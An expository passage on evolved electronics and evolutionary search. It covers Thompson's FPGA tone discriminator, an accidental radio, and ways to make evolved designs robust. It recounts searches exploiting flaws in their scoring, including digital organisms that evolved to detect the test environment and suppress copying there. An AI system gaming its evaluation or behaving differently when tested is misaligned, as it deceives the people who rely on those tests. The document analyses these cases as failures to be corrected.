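The ripple at round 220 was faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1, which already showed that they were not working as logic gates. Thompson thought a digital designer would find the waveforms at round 2,550 absurd. The final output looks perfectly digital only because the score rewarded that. Davidson (1997) reports in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a *New Scientist* article, that further evolution produced a circuit that could distinguish the spoken words "go" and "stop".

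### Finding the parts that matter

Thompson first traced which cells and wires had any path to the output, and only about half did. Next he looked for the largest set of cells, with or without such a path, that he could disable together without affecting the circuit's behavior. His program picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1) and measured the score more carefully than during the search. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another.

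Some clamps reduced performance too little to measure individually, but together they caused a noticeable loss. Thompson dealt with these by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch occasional spikes. He ended up with a working circuit of 32 cells.

Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner had only a small effect, such as a few unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. But clamping one at the bottom right had a large effect, although its own output was unused. Two signals that the circuit used passed through this cell between its neighbors. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells affected the others through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

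Popular accounts exaggerated the importance of these cells. Davidson wrote that the circuit had five of them in addition to the 32 and stopped working without them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives a total of 37 and has the circuit losing its ability to tell the tones apart when any one of the five is disabled. Thompson counted 32 cells in the whole circuit and reported that only one of the unwired cells caused severe damage when disabled.

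### Moving and heating the circuit

To test whether the circuit depended on one particular piece of silicon, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score. The score measures the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, so the output could have been at the wrong voltage 7 percent of the time during one tone, or 3.5 percent of the time during each.

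Another of the fifty circuits came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more rounds of evolution restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the best circuit again got worse, but another member of the population worked perfectly.

The effect the circuits use must therefore exist in both regions. If the circuits had depended on a flaw at one spot in the silicon, their close relatives would probably not have worked elsewhere. It seems that the search tuned each circuit to the exact delays and capacitances of one region, and that a slightly different circuit suited the other.

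Moving a circuit to another region of the same chip is a mild transplant test, because both regions share a manufacturing history, a temperature and a power supply. Thompson and Layzell later tried the circuit on a second XC6216, where it also performed worse, but they gave no figure.

Retellings of these results claimed that the circuit failed completely anywhere else. In an early one from the same laboratory, *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) wrote that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip, although he added that relatively few further rounds restored it. Christ's College, Cambridge's *The Descent Of The Man-Made* states that the program "wasn't effective" on another chip. Davidson's description of the circuit in its new region as "unreliable" is fairer, because an output that is wrong a few percent of the time is far from total failure,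 though it may be useless in a product.

The repair would also be slow in a factory. At five seconds per circuit, testing all fifty circuits on each new chip would take about four minutes, and another 100 rounds would take about seven hours.

Thompson also measured the circuit's response to other frequencies. With the chip's case at 31 °C, about the middle of the temperature range during evolution, the output stayed at 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. In between, it flickered between the two voltages, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. Both test tones were therefore well outside this intermediate range.

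He then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The changeover frequency rose and fell with the temperature. At 43 °C, the output occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts during the fast tone. At 23.5 °C, it sometimes jumped to 5 volts during the slow tone. Conventional digital chips usually behave the same at all temperatures until they near their limits, then fail abruptly. Layzell puts their usual range at around ±60 °C, compared with ±5 °C for this circuit.

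### How the circuit tells the tones apart

None of these tests explained how gates that respond in nanoseconds could distinguish 50 microseconds from 500. Thompson's early idea, as he described it to Davidson, was that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the signal, which then interfered with the original. In 1999 he and Layzell published an analysis of the circuit that ruled this out.

They first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates, which gave them a diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contains several loops, but in many of its gates one input can override the others. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0. While the incoming tone is high, a series of such gates breaks every loop in parts A and B, and all the gates there settle within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, a loop that holds the output steady, doesn't change during this time either.

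Thompson and Layzell then noticed that the output changed only when the input signal dropped from high to low. They tried single pulses, which had never occurred during evolution, and the circuit also sorted these correctly. A short pulse set the output high and a long pulse set it low, within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The gap between pulses could be any length down to 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit responds to how long a pulse lasted, although none of its gates seems to do anything during the pulse.

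They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption in this type of chip rises when internal voltages change. During the pulse, the chip's consumption fell back to its resting level. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working, and saw no activity. To catch pulses too brief to reach a pin, they built a detector out of two cells, and it detected none.

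Next they simulated the circuit in PSPICE, a standard circuit simulator, with many values for the delays and stray capacitances, but it never worked. They also built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, imitating how the FPGA makes its gates and approximating its delays, and this version failed too. The circuit apparently measures time using a property of the FPGA that the logic diagram and the usual corrections to it leave out.

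Thompson and Layzell found more direct evidence in an ancestor of the circuit, the first in the run to respond to frequency at all. After each pulse, the ancestor's output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits have the same logic diagram and differ only in details that digital designers ignore, such as which neighbor supplies a signal that a cell doesn't use. A digital simulation would have given both circuits the same score, so only a search on hardware could have favored the one that responded to pulse length.

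In the finished circuit, part A begins to oscillate in one of two ways when the pulse ends. Parts B and C turn the difference during the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. This second stage, which Thompson and Layzell reproduced in simulation, depends on the exact delays of the signals from A to B and C.

This also explains the unwired cells, the circuit's most famous oddity. They all lie on or beside the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The cells therefore make a fine adjustment to some delays. The deeper mystery is how the pulse's length affects the way part A starts.

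Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden activity in the gates, self-heating, and metastability, in which a circuit lingers between 0 and 1 before settling. Their best guess was that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. Bird and Layzell summarized the work three years later in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* and still called parasitic capacitance only a possibility.

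The guess is at least physically reasonable. A capacitance $C$ that leaks a current $I$ changes by a voltage $\Delta V$ in a time

$$t = \frac{C\,\Delta V}{I}.$$

With 10 femtofarads, a plausible value for a short wire in a chip, a leak of 50 picoamperes changes the voltage by one volt in 200 microseconds, which is between the two pulse lengths. The temperature test is weak evidence that the circuit keeps time by leaking charge. Heat moved the changeover to shorter pulses, and charge leaks faster from a warm chip. If the circuit relied on gate delays instead, heat should have moved the changeover to longer pulses, because such gates normally slow down as they warm up. But heat also affects parts B and C, so the test is not conclusive.

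The dissection did not identify the circuit's central effect, but it did help to show whether the circuit would keep working over long periods. Some circuits behave well for a long time and then suddenly change because of their own internal dynamics, which a five-second test would miss. In this circuit, the gates return to the same fixed state during every high half of the tone, so Thompson and Layzell considered such a change highly unlikely.

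### A board that is easier to probe

The inside of an FPGA is hard to probe with instruments, so Layzell built a test board he called the evolvable motherboard. A program can use the board's roughly 1,500 electronic switches to connect plug-in components, such as transistors, in any arrangement.

Layzell's first task was a NOT gate, which outputs a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high. He put a poor hand-made gate with a single transistor into the starting population, and in 470 rounds the best score tripled. The improved gate connected every spare path to ground, the 0-volt line. Each closed switch has a resistance of about 50 ohms, and several resistances side by side act as a smaller one, so the extra connections lowered the resistance between the transistor and ground. This layout was strange, but it relied on a modeled effect, since Layzell knew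 that his switches had resistance and Ohm's law explains the improvement.

When he started from random circuits instead, he got a nearly perfect NOT gate with no connection to the 0-volt line. This was the circuit that reached ground through his oscilloscope. It depended on that outside connection but not on its individual transistors, since it scored almost the same when he replaced them. A transplant test on the same bench would have missed the problem, because the new copy would have been attached to the same oscilloscope.

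The oscillators had the opposite weakness. Layzell wanted a steady 25 kHz signal from ten transistors without capacitors, since large capacitors are hard to make inside a chip. Bird and Layzell report that ten of the twenty runs came within 1 percent of this frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. But when they replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30 percent.

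Fast components can produce a slow signal by combining two fast oscillations of slightly different frequencies, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The combined signal rises and falls at the beat frequency, $f_1 - f_2$. An earlier circuit that Thompson evolved in simulation, using gates with delays of about a nanosecond, produced a 4 kHz signal this way. Any model of oscillating gates includes beats, but a design based on them can still be very fragile. If the fast oscillations are near 50 MHz, an error of 0.1 percent in one of them changes the beat frequency by 50 kHz, more than ten times the intended 4 kHz.

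Bird and Layzell probed one of the new oscillators and found that it did not use beats. They suspected that the board's switches played an important role, because these are semiconductor devices with some capacitance. They could measure a switch's inputs and outputs, but not what happened inside it.

### The accidental radio

The radio came out of the same effort to evolve oscillators, because of a compromise in the score. A network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages are set precisely, which almost never happens by chance. Layzell's first attempts, which rewarded only oscillation, got nowhere. He therefore began to reward any output, even noise:

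$$\text{score} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\Big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\Big).$$

Here $a$ is the output's average amplitude and $f$ its average frequency over 20 samples, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and $k$ is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency. Below 60 Hz, only $a$ counted, because Layzell wanted to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

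The term $a$ helped the search get started by rewarding amplifiers. But an amplifier that picks up a steady outside signal also earns points for frequency. Layzell had guarded against one such signal, the mains, but the computers in the laboratory gave off others. According to Bird and Layzell, some circuits apparently amplified radio signals that were stable enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to score well. On an oscilloscope, the outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency.

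A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near and fell if that person was grounded. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a second account by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, contained an editing error that gave the researchers credit for making the aerial. The journal later printed a correction, since the experiment was interesting precisely because they hadn't made it.

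The tone discriminator did its intended job and the radio did not, though the two are often cited as examples of the same thing. The discriminator told the two tones apart, but by means that nobody had modeled. The radio was meant to be an oscillator, which has to generate its own signal. It didn't generate one, but the score checked only whether a suitable signal came out.

The two problems also have different remedies. Layzell could have prevented the radio by improving the score, for example by demanding a larger amplitude or by shielding the board from radio waves. No such change would have exposed the discriminator's weakness, because its output was correct and the weakness appears only under other conditions or on other hardware. The oscillators that stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron belong with the discriminator, because they did produce an oscillation, though only after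 a particular starting procedure.

| Circuit | Does its intended job? | Depends on | With nominally identical parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | yes | an unidentified property of the chip | somewhat worse |
| NOT gate without a ground wire | yes, with the oscilloscope attached | a path to ground through the oscilloscope | almost the same |
| 25 kHz oscillators | yes | unidentified, perhaps the switches | frequency changes by up to 30 percent |
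| Accidental radio | no | signals from nearby computers | not reported |

### Using unmodeled physics on purpose

Thompson deliberately let his circuits use unmodeled effects. He argued that restricting circuits to keep them understandable wastes much of what silicon can do. He compared his approach to Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" of 1949, which showed sophisticated behavior with very few electronic parts. He also compared it to Carver Mead's work on chips that use the natural behavior of semiconductors instead of forcing them into chosen functions.

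Conventional design restrictions can require extra components. Layzell's example is a simple amplifier built around the BC109, a common transistor whose current gain is typically 350 but varies from 200 to 800 between specimens. Someone who knows the gain of one specimen can build the amplifier with two resistors, but it would fail with a different specimen. The standard version works with any specimen above a minimum gain but needs about four times as many external components. An evolved circuit that only has to work with one set of parts can omit the extra components.

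It is less clear how much the tone discriminator saved. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, but admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". Davidson wrote that Thompson's method used fewer than one-tenth of the components of a human design.

A rough count suggests a smaller saving. Three inverting cells in a ring, with delays of 5 nanoseconds each, repeat every 30 nanoseconds. Thirteen stages that each halve the frequency would stretch this to about 250 microseconds, which lies between the two pulse lengths of 50 and 500 microseconds. Each stage needs at least two cells to store its two values, so the ring and stages together need about 30. Resetting the count, storing the answer and connecting everything would take more cells, perhaps enough to make the circuit two or three times as large as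 the evolved one. But it would tolerate moderate changes in the delays, because 250 microseconds is far from both pulse lengths.

Unmodeled physics may be more useful for building sensors. Bird and Layzell compare the radio to a device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulfate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where there was none. Whenever the device responded as he wanted, he increased the current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day he had a device that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He made others that responded to magnetism or acidity, and he never specified how the threads should detect any of these.

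Evolved circuits might also teach engineers something new. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesized that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of those they miss, which may include better designs. Engineers could then analyze an evolved circuit and reuse its tricks. Dissecting the tone discriminator didn't yield a reusable trick, because engineers can't deliberately reproduce an effect they haven't identified.

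Thompson, Harvey and Husbands acknowledged from the start, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1996), that freedom from the usual constraints "comes at some cost". Kuyucu (2010), in *Evolution of circuits in hardware and the evolvability of artificial development*, describes circuits evolved on real hardware as guaranteed to work, but adds that evolving digital circuits this way can cause reliability problems. The guarantee covers only the hardware and conditions used in the search. For example, a tone discriminator that needs a temperature controller loses much of the benefit of its small size, because the controller adds cost and uses power.

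Making such circuits more reliable may also remove their advantage. Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. A circuit that must work on every chip can only use effects they all share. Layzell thought such testing was the only practical way to get reproducible circuits without fixing constraints in advance, but he worried that it would exclude many of the physical effects that made the approach interesting.

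Engineers also disagree about whether they must understand a circuit before trusting it. In Davidson's article, Inman Harvey of Sussex asked who could be sued if an evolved part that nobody understood failed in a safety-critical system. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher on computer architectures, answered that nobody tests every possibility inside a microprocessor either. They agreed that safety would have to be ensured by exhaustive testing under all likely combinations of inputs and conditions.

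The comparison with microprocessors is weaker than it looks, because engineers have a model of the microprocessor and can use it to work out which temperatures, voltages and speeds to test. Without a model, they have to guess what to test, and hardly anyone would have thought of a soldering iron on the next workbench. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn of the ST5 antenna team recalls experiments in which someone had accidentally powered the circuits through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire ruined many of the most promising circuits.

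Lohn divides engineers into those who accept a black box that works and those who need to know what is inside. His antennas were safer black boxes than the tone discriminator, because the team could calculate how they would perform in a new setting, while no one could calculate how the discriminator would perform on a new chip.

Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* found no mainstream application for evolvable hardware. However, chip makers use the small differences between chips that spoiled Thompson's circuit when he moved it. A "physical unclonable function" turns these differences into an identifying code for each chip. Dependence on one piece of silicon is an advantage in this case because a copied design won't reproduce the code.

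Other researchers apply evolution to materials that nobody has arranged into circuits. Julian Miller and Keith Downing named this "evolution in materio" in 2002. According to New Electronics' *Programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality*, the main obstacle is making matter that people can program in useful ways. A team at the University of Twente has used networks of up to 100 gold particles, each 20 nanometers across. According to EEJournal's *Designless brain like chips created through artificial evolution*, the researchers don't know exactly how the particles connect. They therefore can't work out the right control signals in advance, so they evolve them on the network itself. This takes less than an hour, according to I-Connect007, so repeating the search for each new network may be practical.

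## Experiments that change the conditions under which designs are scored

Researchers who evolve control signals separately for each gold-particle network accept that each solution will fit only one piece of hardware. Others have tried to keep designs from depending on one chip or simulator by correcting the simulator, varying it at random, or testing every candidate on several chips. These changes can remove a dependence, but usually only on the things the researcher thought to change.

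### Patching a simulator

In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to swim, but Lehman and colleagues report that some shot through the water at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Sims's program calculated motion with the Euler method, which advances time in short steps and treats each part's speed and acceleration as constant within a step. This worked well for ordinary movements, but the errors added up in fast ones.

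A weight on a spring shows how the method can create energy. Let $x$ be the weight's displacement, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ the rate at which it oscillates (in radians per second) and $h$ the length of a time step. The simplest version of the method calculates the next values as

$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x.$$

The energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2x^2$, and substituting the new values gives

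$$v'^2 + \omega^2x'^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,(v^2 + \omega^2x^2).$$

The simulated weight gains energy at every step, whereas a real weight without friction would keep the same energy. If $\omega h$ is 0.01, the energy grows by about 6.5 percent in a full swing. If the weight oscillates fifty times as fast, the energy grows more than sixteenfold. Errors of this kind presumably powered Sims's swimmers, and a search that rewards speed will favor the movements that produce the most error.

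Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. After Sims patched these faults, the search produced many other ways of moving that did not violate the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had similar trouble with simulated soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the search produced robots with only a few. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the collision. The program then pushed them out, and the resulting vibration moved the robot quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum number of cells and adjusted the time step. Further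 work with the same system produced animal-like gaits, including an inchworm's crawl driven by opposing muscles.

William Punch and a group of physicists had less success. They searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between atoms to score them. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists had presumably tested their model only at distances that occur in real carbon. After they changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping, the search found low-energy arrangements that violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

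Patching removed the known faults in all three cases, but in Punch's it uncovered another. We can't estimate from such stories how often either outcome occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and selected 32 of 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many searches the contributors had run without incident. The stories also favor absurd results, because those are easy to notice. An artifact that made a sensible-looking gait 5 percent faster would probably have gone unreported.

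### Removing a pattern from the test

Patching requires the researcher to know about the fault, but sometimes making part of the test unpredictable is enough. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The program had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last time. This trick stopped working when the researchers randomized the order.

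Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with a high mutation rate. He needed more than one correction to keep faster copying from confusing the results. He first tested every mutant in a separate environment and eliminated any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

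He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. That helped, but copying rates continued to rise. Certain tasks sped up an organism's copying, and some organisms now performed them at random, only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and, if it passed, could copy faster afterward.

Repeating the test would have caught many of these organisms. One that performed the tasks half the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand times. But one that performed them 5 percent of the time would still pass all ten about 60 percent of the time, so smaller gains could go undetected and accumulate. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster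 than its ancestors.

### Noise as a design tool

Jakobi turned random variation into a general method for evolving robot controllers in simulation. His simulations reproduce only what the robot needs for its task, called the base set, and vary everything else at random from trial to trial. They also vary the base set somewhat to cover errors in how the program represents it. A controller survives only if it scores well in trial after trial.

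His uncertain sensor, which returns an unknown value between 0 and 13, can serve as an example. Suppose one controller scores 10 when the value is exactly 7 and 0 otherwise, while a second ignores the sensor and always scores 6. If the program always returns 7, the first controller wins. If the program picks one of the 14 whole numbers at random for each trial, the first controller averages about 0.7 and the second still scores 6.

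The number of trials also matters. If 50 controllers in a population depend on the value 7 and each gets a single trial with its own random value, the probability that at least one of them scores 10 is about 97 percent. The search would then often favor a lucky controller, as it did with antennas in the neutrino project. If each controller instead gets two trials and is judged by its lowest score, the probability falls to about 23 percent. With five trials, it is less than one in ten thousand.

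A controller can also come to depend on the noise. If a simulated sensor returns a new random number at every reading, a robot stuck in a corner can use those numbers to move at random and escape. If the real sensor is steadier, the real robot will stay stuck. Choosing the random value once and keeping it for the whole trial avoids this problem, because the controller still can't predict the value, but a constant value can't generate random movements.

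Jakobi tested the method on two robots. Some of the controllers he evolved let the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, remember which side it had passed a lamp on. Others let a robot at Sussex, which had a camera and hung from an overhead frame, tell a triangle from a square and steer toward the triangle. The controllers that scored reliably in simulation also worked robustly on the real robots.

Jakobi hypothesized that if a simulation follows these rules, it doesn't matter how inaccurate or incomplete it is. This depends heavily on the choice of base set. The designer must know enough about the task to include the real interactions that make it possible, and must recognize which features of the program are arbitrary to be able to vary them. We can't tell from two successful tasks how often designers will manage this for complicated ones.

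Engineers who train neural networks to control robots now use a closely related method called domain randomization. In each simulated trial, the program may change the friction, the masses of the robot's parts, the delay in its motors or the appearance of its surroundings. They hope the controller will then handle the real world as one more variation.

### One circuit on several chips

Experiments on hardware can vary the chips and their surroundings, just as experiments in simulation can vary the simulator. Thompson planned to do this by scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes the equipment, which Thompson called the "Evolvatron" in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). It exposed candidate circuits to a set of controlled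 environmental conditions during the search.

Thompson and colleagues argued for robustness suited to the particular task, circuit and material. A circuit evolved this way has to tolerate only the conditions it will encounter, so the designer must identify those conditions correctly.

Thompson and Layzell then published another experiment in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). This time they scored circuits under a range of conditions and supplied a steady 6 MHz signal, which a circuit could use as a clock or ignore. Gordon and Bentley, in their survey *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe the experiment as similar to the original tone experiment.

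The evolved circuit used the clock. When Thompson and Layzell simulated it with the digital version of PSPICE, the simulation behaved exactly like the real circuit. No simulation of the original tone discriminator had worked. The new circuit therefore relied only on effects included in the digital model, even though nothing in the search required this.

The circuit was still strange. The simulation showed many transients (brief changes in signals before they settle), and Thompson suggested that evolution can find digital circuits that human designers would not consider. If he is right, a search can avoid relying on unmodeled effects and still produce unfamiliar designs. The circuit would then be in the same category as the ST5 antenna, because its unusual form relies on effects that the designer can calculate.

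We can't tell from this experiment how much of this change came from the varied conditions, because the clock alone makes the task much easier to solve conventionally. At 6 MHz, a 50-microsecond pulse lasts 300 clock cycles and a 500-microsecond pulse lasts 3,000. A ten-stage counter reaches 1,024 after about 171 microseconds, so it can easily distinguish the two pulses. To find out which change mattered, someone would have to run the search with a clock on a single chip under fixed conditions, and also without a clock under varied conditions.

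Agreement with the simulation is useful in any case, because it lets a designer calculate how the circuit would respond to slower gates or a different clock rate. Without a working simulation, even success on ten chips gives limited assurance that the circuit will work on the next one. A circuit that fails on a quarter of all chips still has a 5.6 percent chance of working on ten picked at random. The risk is higher after a search, because it has compared thousands of circuits on the same ten chips and may have favored one that happens to suit them. The designer should therefore test the finished circuit on new chips. If it works on all 59 of 59 new chips, the designer can be 95 percent confident that it would fail on fewer than 5 percent of chips made the same way.

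### Oscillators on current chips

For many years, hardly anyone could repeat Thompson's experiments because Xilinx had discontinued the XC6200 family and manufacturers had stopped publishing the formats of their configuration files. Researchers could no longer tell what each bit did, so they couldn't let a program change the bits freely. That changed when engineers worked out the format for the Lattice iCE40, an inexpensive, low-power FPGA, and demonstrated their work in 2015.

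Whitley and colleagues used this chip to test whether evolved circuits still depend on individual pieces of silicon. They first made an ordinary oscillator by hand, connecting 96 cells in sequence, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model at room temperature. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent, so even a simple hand-made circuit varies between chips when it has no clock.

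They then evolved a much slower oscillator, modeled on one that Thompson had evolved in the 1990s. The program counted pulses for one second and set the score to

$$\frac{1}{|f-n|},$$

where $f$ is the target number of pulses and $n$ the measured number. The best circuit reached the target within about 75 rounds, but it was not very steady. Its frequency could differ from the target by as much as 100 Hz, and its output stayed high except for short dips at irregular intervals. A count over one second can't distinguish evenly spaced pulses from irregular ones, and Whitley and colleagues suggest that the length of the test may be one reason for the instability.

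When they moved the circuit to three other chips, two produced no measurable output. The third oscillated at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz, varying by 5 kHz in either direction.

When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to 0 volts. Normal behavior returned as the chip cooled. At 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed to near its usual temperature.

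These results show what can happen when a search uses one chip in one environment. However, they come from a single evolved circuit, which was unstable on its own chip and is therefore a poor example of the best such a search can achieve. A second search that scored circuits on all four chips would have shown whether varied scoring reduces the problem, but Whitley and colleagues did not run one.

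An earlier paper from Bell Labs, *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), also found that the frequencies of evolved oscillators depended on temperature and on the individual piece of silicon. Its oscillators met their frequency targets through aliasing, in which a fast signal looks like a slow one because the instrument reads it too rarely. For example, an instrument that takes 10,000 readings per second gets the same readings from an 11 kHz wave as from a 1 kHz wave. Testing more chips would not have revealed this weakness, because they would all pass the same faulty test. Taking readings at irregular intervals would expose it, so the measuring method is also worth varying.

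More experiments of this kind are now practical. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40 and could reconfigure the chip at over 130 times the rate of previous approaches. This shortens loading but not the test itself, which took Thompson five seconds per circuit.

### Scoring in simulation and on hardware together

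A search could also require the same design to work both in simulation and on hardware. Adrian Stoica and colleagues introduced the name "mixtrinsic evolution" in 2000 for a search that scores candidates partly in simulation and partly on hardware. Whitley and colleagues list it as a branch of evolvable hardware.

The program can score every candidate both in simulation and on the chip, and keep the worse result. A design that depends on a simulator artifact will do badly on the chip, while one that depends on an unmodeled effect will do badly in simulation. Both get low scores, so the search favors designs that rely on modeled effects. A design could still get through by using an artifact in the simulation and an unrelated physical effect on the chip, but it would have to happen to benefit from both.

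| Scoring method | Can an artifact raise the score? | Can an unmodeled effect raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation | yes | no |
| Simulation with random variation | only if it survives the variation | no |
| One chip | no | yes |
| Several chips in varied conditions | no | only if it works in all of them |
| Worse of simulation and hardware | rarely | rarely |

The last method gives up most of what attracted Thompson to hardware. His original tone discriminator would have scored poorly, because no simulation could reproduce it. The method also needs a simulation that is reasonably accurate for good designs, or it will reject those too. If the program instead scores each candidate in only one place, chosen at random, a design that depends on an artifact may survive for several rounds, just as a lucky controller can survive a single noisy trial.

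### The price of working everywhere

A design that has to work under many conditions may perform worse under each of them. Suppose a circuit has one adjustable setting $g$, the best value of that setting at a given temperature is $\theta$, and performance falls by $(g-\theta)^2$ when the setting is wrong. If $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between $-w$ and $w$, the best fixed setting is zero, and the average loss is

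$$\frac{1}{2w}\int_{-w}^{w}\theta^2\,d\theta = \frac{w^2}{3}.$$

Doubling the range of conditions quadruples the loss. Dividing the range into five equal bands and using a separate setting for each reduces the loss to one twenty-fifth of its original value.

NASA has explored a similar division for electronics in extreme temperatures. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a logic gate, evolved at 27 °C, that gave an increasingly strong false response as the temperature rose to 180 °C. The researchers evolved another gate for 180 °C and proposed using a different circuit in each temperature band. The device would need to sense its temperature and reconfigure itself, but no single circuit would have to cover the full range. NASA is also interested in environments below −220 °C and above 470 °C, where a single circuit for all conditions would be especially hard to find.

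Manufacturers can also adjust each copy separately. Gordon and Bentley describe a system that used evolution to tune the filters in mobile phones after production, correcting for small differences between components. This let the manufacturer use cheaper components and discard fewer finished circuits. The search only adjusted a circuit the designers had already chosen, so they did not have to trust an unexplained layout.

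Testing each circuit on several chips can also take much longer. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load a circuit onto their chip. At that rate, a search that tests 50 circuits in each of 100 rounds needs almost five hours of loading, or more than 19 hours if it uses four chips one after another. Loading the same circuit onto all four chips at once takes more equipment but hardly more time than using one. The program can't save time by sending different circuits to different chips, because a circuit might then win only by being assigned to a chip that suits it.

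Thompson's search took two to three weeks on one chip, and would have taken about half a year on ten chips tested in turn. Running ten chips together, each at its own temperature, avoids most of that delay. But if every chip stays at one temperature, the search never tests how the chip that works well in the cold behaves when it gets hot. Three temperatures, three supply voltages and ten chips give 90 combinations, and this arrangement tests only ten of them.

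### Variation that doesn't help

Changing the test from round to round is less effective than testing every candidate under all the important conditions. In an experiment described by Gordon and Bentley, Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, a task with only 64 possible pairs of inputs. Circuits evolved on a fixed subset of these pairs did not work for all the others. Drawing a new random subset in every round did not produce a general solution either. Gordon and Bentley suggest that evolution retained little from earlier rounds in this problem, so a change that helped with the current inputs could undo earlier gains.

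The same researchers had more success with circuits that calculate square roots. Some gave acceptable answers even though the search had left out certain inputs. In these cases, the omitted inputs tested the least significant digits of the result, where an error changes the answer only slightly. In multiplication, however, all inputs carry about the same amount of information, so success on one part of the table is little evidence of success on the rest.

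Testing every input combination soon becomes impossible as circuits gain input pins. A circuit with 80 input pins has $2^{80}$ combinations, which would take about 38 billion years to test at a million per second.

A search can avoid this problem by adopting some of the restrictions that digital designers use. Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory evolved circuits for a chip that would fail after roughly 10,000 reconfigurations. A search with 250,000 trials, like Thompson's, would have worn out about 25 of these chips, so the researchers scored the circuits in a logic simulator. They also prohibited feedback loops, which prevented any circuit from depending on the exact delays in the simulation. The finished circuit therefore behaved the same on the chip as in the simulator, apart from a short delay.

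This protection doesn't depend on how many conditions the researchers tested, because it excludes an entire source of trouble. But it also excludes every useful circuit with feedback, including anything like the original tone discriminator. Testing under varied conditions allows more designs but can miss a dependence that appears only in an untested condition.

Some errors also persist however the test varies. Choosing a random time step for each of Sims's creatures would not have fixed the Euler method, because the factor $1+h^2\omega^2$ is greater than 1 for every step length. Swimmers that twitched fast would have gained spurious energy in every trial. Sims needed a more accurate calculation, because random variation would only have changed the size of that gain.

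## Gravitational-wave detector designs explained after the fact

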